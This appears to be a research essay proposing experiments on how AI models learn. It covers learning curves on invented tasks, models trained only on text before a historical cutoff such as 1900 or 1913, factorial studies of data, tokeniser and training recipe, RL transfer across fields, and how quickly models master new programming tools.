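Forecasters disagree about how well AI will handle rare and changing work partly because they disagree about how models learn, and the existing evidence is often consistent with both views. Most tests rank models without varying one possible cause at a time. Researchers outside AI laboratories could run better experiments on small models now, though answering some questions would require a laboratory's private records.

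### Learning curves on an invented task

The most direct experiment would be to give people and models the same new task and measure their error after 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, keeping the instructions, example order, tools and thinking time fixed. If models started well behind people but improved at the same rate, the main weakness would be poor OOD generalisation, as Sutskever thinks. If they started level and fell behind, the main weakness would be poor sample efficiency, which Patel stresses.

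If a learner's error halves every k examples, its errors before training and after m examples give the rate:

k = m / log₂(e(0)/e(m))

Suppose a person and a model both start with an error of 60%, and ten examples bring the person to 15% and the model to 30%. Then k is 5 for the person and 10 for the model, so the model needs twice as many examples as the person to halve its error.

Tasks that are new to a model are hard to find. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) describes invented algorithms with invented names, such as "vantril", the number of different digits in a number. After training on nine Python examples, capable models could write each algorithm in more than one other programming language. But "vantril" was only a new name for a familiar task, counting digits. Such a task also gives an uninformative learning curve, because a learner can't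 compute a vantril until it has the definition, and then it needs few examples. A new card game would work better, since someone who has read the rules still has to learn to play well.

Researchers could also test why a learner improves slowly. Mittal and colleagues have one model play the first few games in a series, then give the full record to another model, which plays the rest. Changing only the first player measures how well each candidate gathers information, and changing only the second measures how well each uses it. A person could take either role. If a model given a person's record played as well as a person, its weakness would be in choosing what to try.

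A strong model could spoil the result by turning the task into a familiar one, as the coding agents that Sharma and colleagues tested did with Python, so researchers should run the test with and without such tools. A company might also train on the prompts it receives, so researchers should use each game only once. Outsiders can run the whole experiment on open models, but with closed models they may only be able to put examples in the prompt. Researchers also couldn't tell from the curves where a learner's starting point came from, which Byrnes's driving challenge tries to control.

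### Models that stop at a past date

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. A controlled version would vary the cutoff date and keep the network and training method fixed.

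Developers have to train such a model from scratch, because telling a modern model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). Several groups have now trained historical models. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduced TypewriterLM and compared it with others. In the table, a model counts as recalling an event if it gives correct information that wasn't in the question.

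| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled | School science test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | – | – | 77.4% |

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has made the closest attempt so far at Hassabis's test. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He then described to the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, as well as the lift thought experiment that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta,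 but it mostly failed and imitated the language of old physics books.

That answer stands out because we know what physicists discovered later. If a judge picks the best of a thousand answers, the judge does part of the discovering. A fair test would require the model to choose one theory and derive predictions from it.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested a different kind of novelty. They showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few Python programs and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved only problems that needed a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, talkie changed a plus to a minus to turn a program that encodes messages into one that decodes them. Scores rose slowly with training computation but stayed far below those of matching models trained on web text.

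Later knowledge leaks into these models easily. Talkie, for example, contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to library records that date a series by its first volume. Such records could also let in relativity papers from a physics journal founded in the nineteenth century. The low figures in the table probably understate the problem, because these models don't retain much of their training text. If TypewriterLM retains leaked events at the same rate as events from before its cutoff, its training text covers about 3% of the later events. A tokeniser can also leak later knowledge, because its list of tokens reflects the text used to build it. The developer of *edo cutoff 1b*, a Japanese model with an 1868 cutoff, trained a new tokeniser for this reason.

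A success without leakage would be strong evidence against Sutskever's view that models generalise far worse than people. A failure would be harder to interpret, because it could come from poor generalisation or poor sample efficiency. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT but far less than frontier models use. A 1911 model couldn't match frontier models without a much more sample-efficient way of training.

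The training text is also poor. With the same computation, training on conventionally scanned text gave 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Both talkie and TypewriterLM learned mainly from English, whereas Einstein published in German and much of the geometry he needed was in German, French or Italian. Scores also depend on how the questions are worded. When Luo and colleagues rewrote questions about everyday situations in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

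In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind (2026) argues that general relativity could not have come from finding patterns in data, because there was too little data. Einstein had to invent new premises, and Zahavy thinks language models lack a mechanism for this. If so, a model could become as sample-efficient as a person at ordinary work and still fail to invent the premises it needs. Giving the model clues one at a time and counting how many it needs would distinguish a near miss from a complete failure.

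Small versions of these tests are cheap. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes training a 340-million-parameter model with a 1900 cutoff for about $80. Researchers can also avoid historical text altogether. According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. It produced a different, wrong law of gravitation for each system, and no leak could have affected the result.

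Research published after a model's training cutoff offers another substitute. *InquiTree* (2026) reports that AI agents did worse at reproducing such research. Newer papers might be harder, so a better test would compare models on the same papers, with each paper published before some models' cutoffs and after others'.

Talkie could also help settle how much of the data gap is due to prior knowledge. According to its model card, *talkie-1930-coder*, a version trained on 100,000 records of software agents at work, solved 4.48% of 446 real programming tasks. The developer ricdomolm describes the same training for talkie's web-trained twin in *talkie-web-coder*. Training both on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 records would show how many fewer records the twin needs to reach the same score. Knoche's account predicts that it would need far fewer. If the twin improved almost as slowly as talkie,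 that would favour Byrnes's view that the learning algorithm is at fault.

### Crossing data, tokeniser, recipe and post-training

To measure how much each stage of training contributed to past gains, researchers could train models on all sixteen combinations of old and new corpus, tokeniser, pre-training recipe and post-training. They would repeat this at several scales, with the computation fixed at each scale. If the corpus made the largest difference at every scale, that would support Patel's view. If the recipe mattered more in larger runs, that would mean small experiments like his have underestimated the value of model research.

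The design also reveals interactions. Suppose the old corpus and recipe score 40, the new corpus alone raises this to 46, the new recipe alone to 43, and both together to 52. The interaction is

52 − 46 − 43 + 40 = 3

so 3 of the 12 points belong to neither change by itself. Large interactions between pre-training data and post-training would support Raffel's doubt that the stages can be separated.

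In the Dwarkesh Podcast's study, Patel's team ran each of the 49 pairings of recipe and corpus only once. The 12% of variation that their additive model leaves unexplained therefore mixes chance with interactions between recipe and corpus, and repeated runs would separate the two. The choice of score also matters, because at the largest budget the NeoX recipe did worse than GPT-2's on the ten tests but better at predicting unseen text. Newer corpora have also had more time to pick up copies of the test questions, which would make better data look more valuable than it is. To compare tokenisers fairly, researchers should fix the number of bytes of text instead of the number of tokens.

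Researchers outside the frontier laboratories could run this experiment. Training eight pre-training combinations three times at each of three scales (10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 operations) would take about 2.7 × 10^22 operations in total. Trying five model sizes for each would raise the total to 1.3 × 10^23, about half of what it took to pre-train the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Post-training would be hard to judge at the smallest scale, where a model might never earn a reward. Only the frontier laboratories can test whether the results hold for their largest models.

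Patel's team suggest several follow-up studies:

- Repeat the experiment at larger scales, to see whether the gains from data or from model recipes depend more on scale.
- Measure what new, high-quality data adds to a model's abilities, in both pre-training and post-training.
- Take a small, good corpus and compare expanding it with synthetic text against training on it repeatedly.
- Infer the value of data from what laboratories spend on it, relative to computation and researchers.

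The comparison with synthetic text needs a strongly regularised baseline, which the experiments by Yang, Zhang and colleagues lacked. Even if experiments clearly showed that data drove past progress, the pace of future progress would remain uncertain. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to the team that automated researchers could find many improvements to data simply by training on different data and comparing the results.

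### More RL in one field, tests in another

Amodei expects RL to generalise as its tasks become more varied, while Patel expects developers to keep adding skills one at a time. To test this, researchers could train versions of one base model with different amounts of RL computation and different numbers of training environments. They would then test each version on a field far from its training, such as negotiation after training on mathematics, with the same token limit per answer. If Amodei is right, scores in the distant field should keep rising with more RL, and rise faster when the training is more varied. If those scores stay flat while mathematics scores climb, the result would support Patel.

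Researchers should report the gain in the distant field for each tenfold increase in RL. Dividing it by the gain in the training field would be misleading. Suppose RL raises mathematics scores from 50% to 90% and negotiation scores from 20% to 22%, and ten times more RL raises them to 92% and 23%. The ratio of the gains rises from a twentieth to a half only because mathematics is near its ceiling, while the gain in negotiation falls from two points to one.

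A higher score may also reflect better formatting, or skills the base model already had. A control run with random rewards would help measure these effects. Allowing many attempts at each problem would show whether RL had made new problems solvable. Measuring a learning curve after RL would show whether the model now learns faster.

Outsiders can do this with models like Olmo 3, whose training data is public, so they can check how much negotiation the base model was trained on. Only the laboratories can afford frontier amounts of RL. They could learn a lot at little cost by saving versions of a model during an ordinary training run and testing each one on a few distant fields.

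### Spending on skills and delays with new tools

Spending on expert data may show whether new skills are getting easier to add. The total is a poor guide, because

spending = number of skills × expert hours per skill × price per hour

Suppose a laboratory adds 100 skills a year, and its annual spending rises from $1 billion to $2 billion while the price of an hour of work rises from $50 to $150. It then spends twice as much but uses fewer hours per skill, about 133,000 instead of 200,000. Prices may well have risen, since Forethought notes that data companies such as Scale AI have moved from crowdsourced work towards qualified experts.

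If training on one skill makes the next easier, as Amodei expects, the human hours spent per skill should fall. But they would also fall if AI wrote more of the examples, and they might rise if developers aimed for a higher standard or had already covered the easy skills. Only the laboratories and their suppliers have records of these hours. Outsiders see total spending at best, and they can't say exactly what counts as one skill.

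Patel's team propose comparing spending on data with spending on computation and researchers. This would indicate what additional data is worth to a laboratory today, but not how much data contributed in the past, because laboratories paid almost nothing for most of their web text, however much it improved their models.

Anyone can measure how long models take to become competent with a new tool. Researchers would choose a set of newly released tools, write private tests for each, and run every new model on those tests with and without the documentation. If models can use a tool well from its documentation on the day of release, they need few examples. If they become competent only after people have written thousands of programs with it, they depend on data coverage. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) reports tests of models on Gleam and MoonBit, two programming languages with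 almost no public code. Examples or documentation in the prompt helped much less on hard problems, and fine-tuning worked better than either.

The delay in months could shrink merely because developers release models more often. Plotting scores against the amount of public code at each model's training cutoff would avoid this problem. Researchers also need to keep unpopular tools in the sample. If they study only the successful ones, which people write about most, models will seem to learn new tools faster than they do.
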